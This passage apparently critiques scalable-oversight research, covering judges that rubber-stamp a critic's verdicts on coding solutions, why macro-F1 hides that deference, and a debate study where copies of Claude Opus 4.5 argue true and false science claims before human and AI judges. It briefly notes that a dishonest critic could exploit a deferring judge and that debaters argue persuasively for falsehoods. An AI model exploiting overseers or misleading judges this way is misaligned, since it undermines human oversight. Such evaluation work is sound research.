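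The researchers suspect that the judges did something close to that. Their post reports the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, for three coding pairs. For the larger Qwen pair, recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Solutions that fool the critic are probably harder to judge, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers think much of the judge's behaviour is "likely just rubber stamping". This is hard to reconcile with the high rates of checking in the paper. One possible explanation is that judges run the checks the critic suggests.

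### Why macro-F1 cannot replace the comparison

Macro-F1 detects when a judge defers to the solver but not when it defers to the critic. In the larger Qwen pair, a judge that copied every verdict from the critic would have had a macro-F1 of about 0.86, slightly above the actual judge's 0.83. Comparing the judge with the critic's own verdicts is the only way to see how little the judge added. A dishonest critic could exploit a judge that defers to it.

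Macro-F1 can also favour a judge who makes more mistakes than the solver. Suppose a solver is right 95% of the time, and a judge rejects 60% of its wrong solutions and 10% of its right ones. The judge labels 88.5% of solutions correctly, 6.5 points fewer than accepting every solution would, but has a macro-F1 of 0.64 compared with 0.49. The judge's labels are still more useful for training. Whether they are also better for deciding which programs to run depends on how much worse it is to run a faulty program than to discard a good one, which macro-F1 does not take into account.

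### People and AI judges on unfamiliar science

The October study tests whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. One statement in each pair was true. One pair consisted of the claims that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it merely funded research into them. No outside experts checked the statements.

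Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements over three rounds. Judges chose one of the statements before reading the debate and again afterward. The researchers balanced the sample so that about half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). About 21% switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4% switched the other way. Among the 80 in ordinary consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

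These results support the claim that debate moved people towards the truth, but they are weaker evidence that people ended up judging well. With only 92 judgments, 57.6% accuracy is not clearly better than guessing, and its lead over the consultancy group's final score could also be chance. When the researchers combined judgments into groups of three and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after debate reached 65.3%.

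The AI judges started much higher:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | .17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | .48 |

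With debate, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved and only Gemma clearly got worse. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only AI judge the researchers tested with consultancy, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% (p = .041). Some of the small models' losses had little to do with the arguments. Gemma chose correctly 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first, but only 27.3% of the time when it came second.

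The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold true or false general beliefs, which brought their starting accuracy closer to people's. Debate then raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 10, but did not clearly change the accuracy of the other three large models. A judge told to believe something false may only be following instructions, so these results are weaker evidence that debate changes real beliefs.

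### The debaters' missing score

The paper does not report how often Claude Opus 4.5 would have chosen the true statement on its own. The researchers explain that a debater needs more than accuracy, because it must also argue persuasively for statements it knows are false. That is a good reason not to define the gap between debater and judge by accuracy alone, but the debater's accuracy still matters to someone deciding whether to hold a debate or ask the model.

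The AI judges' starting scores are a rough substitute because they come from the same 100 pairs of statements. The five large models scored between 85% and 93% when asked directly. People who had read a debate between copies of Opus 4.5 scored 57.6%, so they would have done at least 27 points better by accepting the answers of any one of those five models. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 10 points higher than these people. Across all the people who judged debates, including those who later discussed them in groups, the most confident 28% of judgments were 75% accurate, which is still below the scores of all five large models.

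If Opus 4.5 would have scored 90% on its own, people must have rejected at least 36% of its right answers after a debate. A judge who always picks the first statement scores only 50% in this design, so indiscriminate acceptance cannot inflate the results, and a measure like macro-F1 would add little. Comparing the result with the model's score alone would still change how it is interpreted.

Opus 4.5's own score on these questions could also change how the AI results look. The researchers chose it as the stronger model based on general benchmarks, but Gemini 3 Flash got 92.9% of these questions right before reading anything, and may have been more accurate on them than the debaters. GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4%, which could be below, equal to or above Opus 4.5's score. Asking Opus 4.5 the same 100 questions, with the prompt the judges had already received, would show which.
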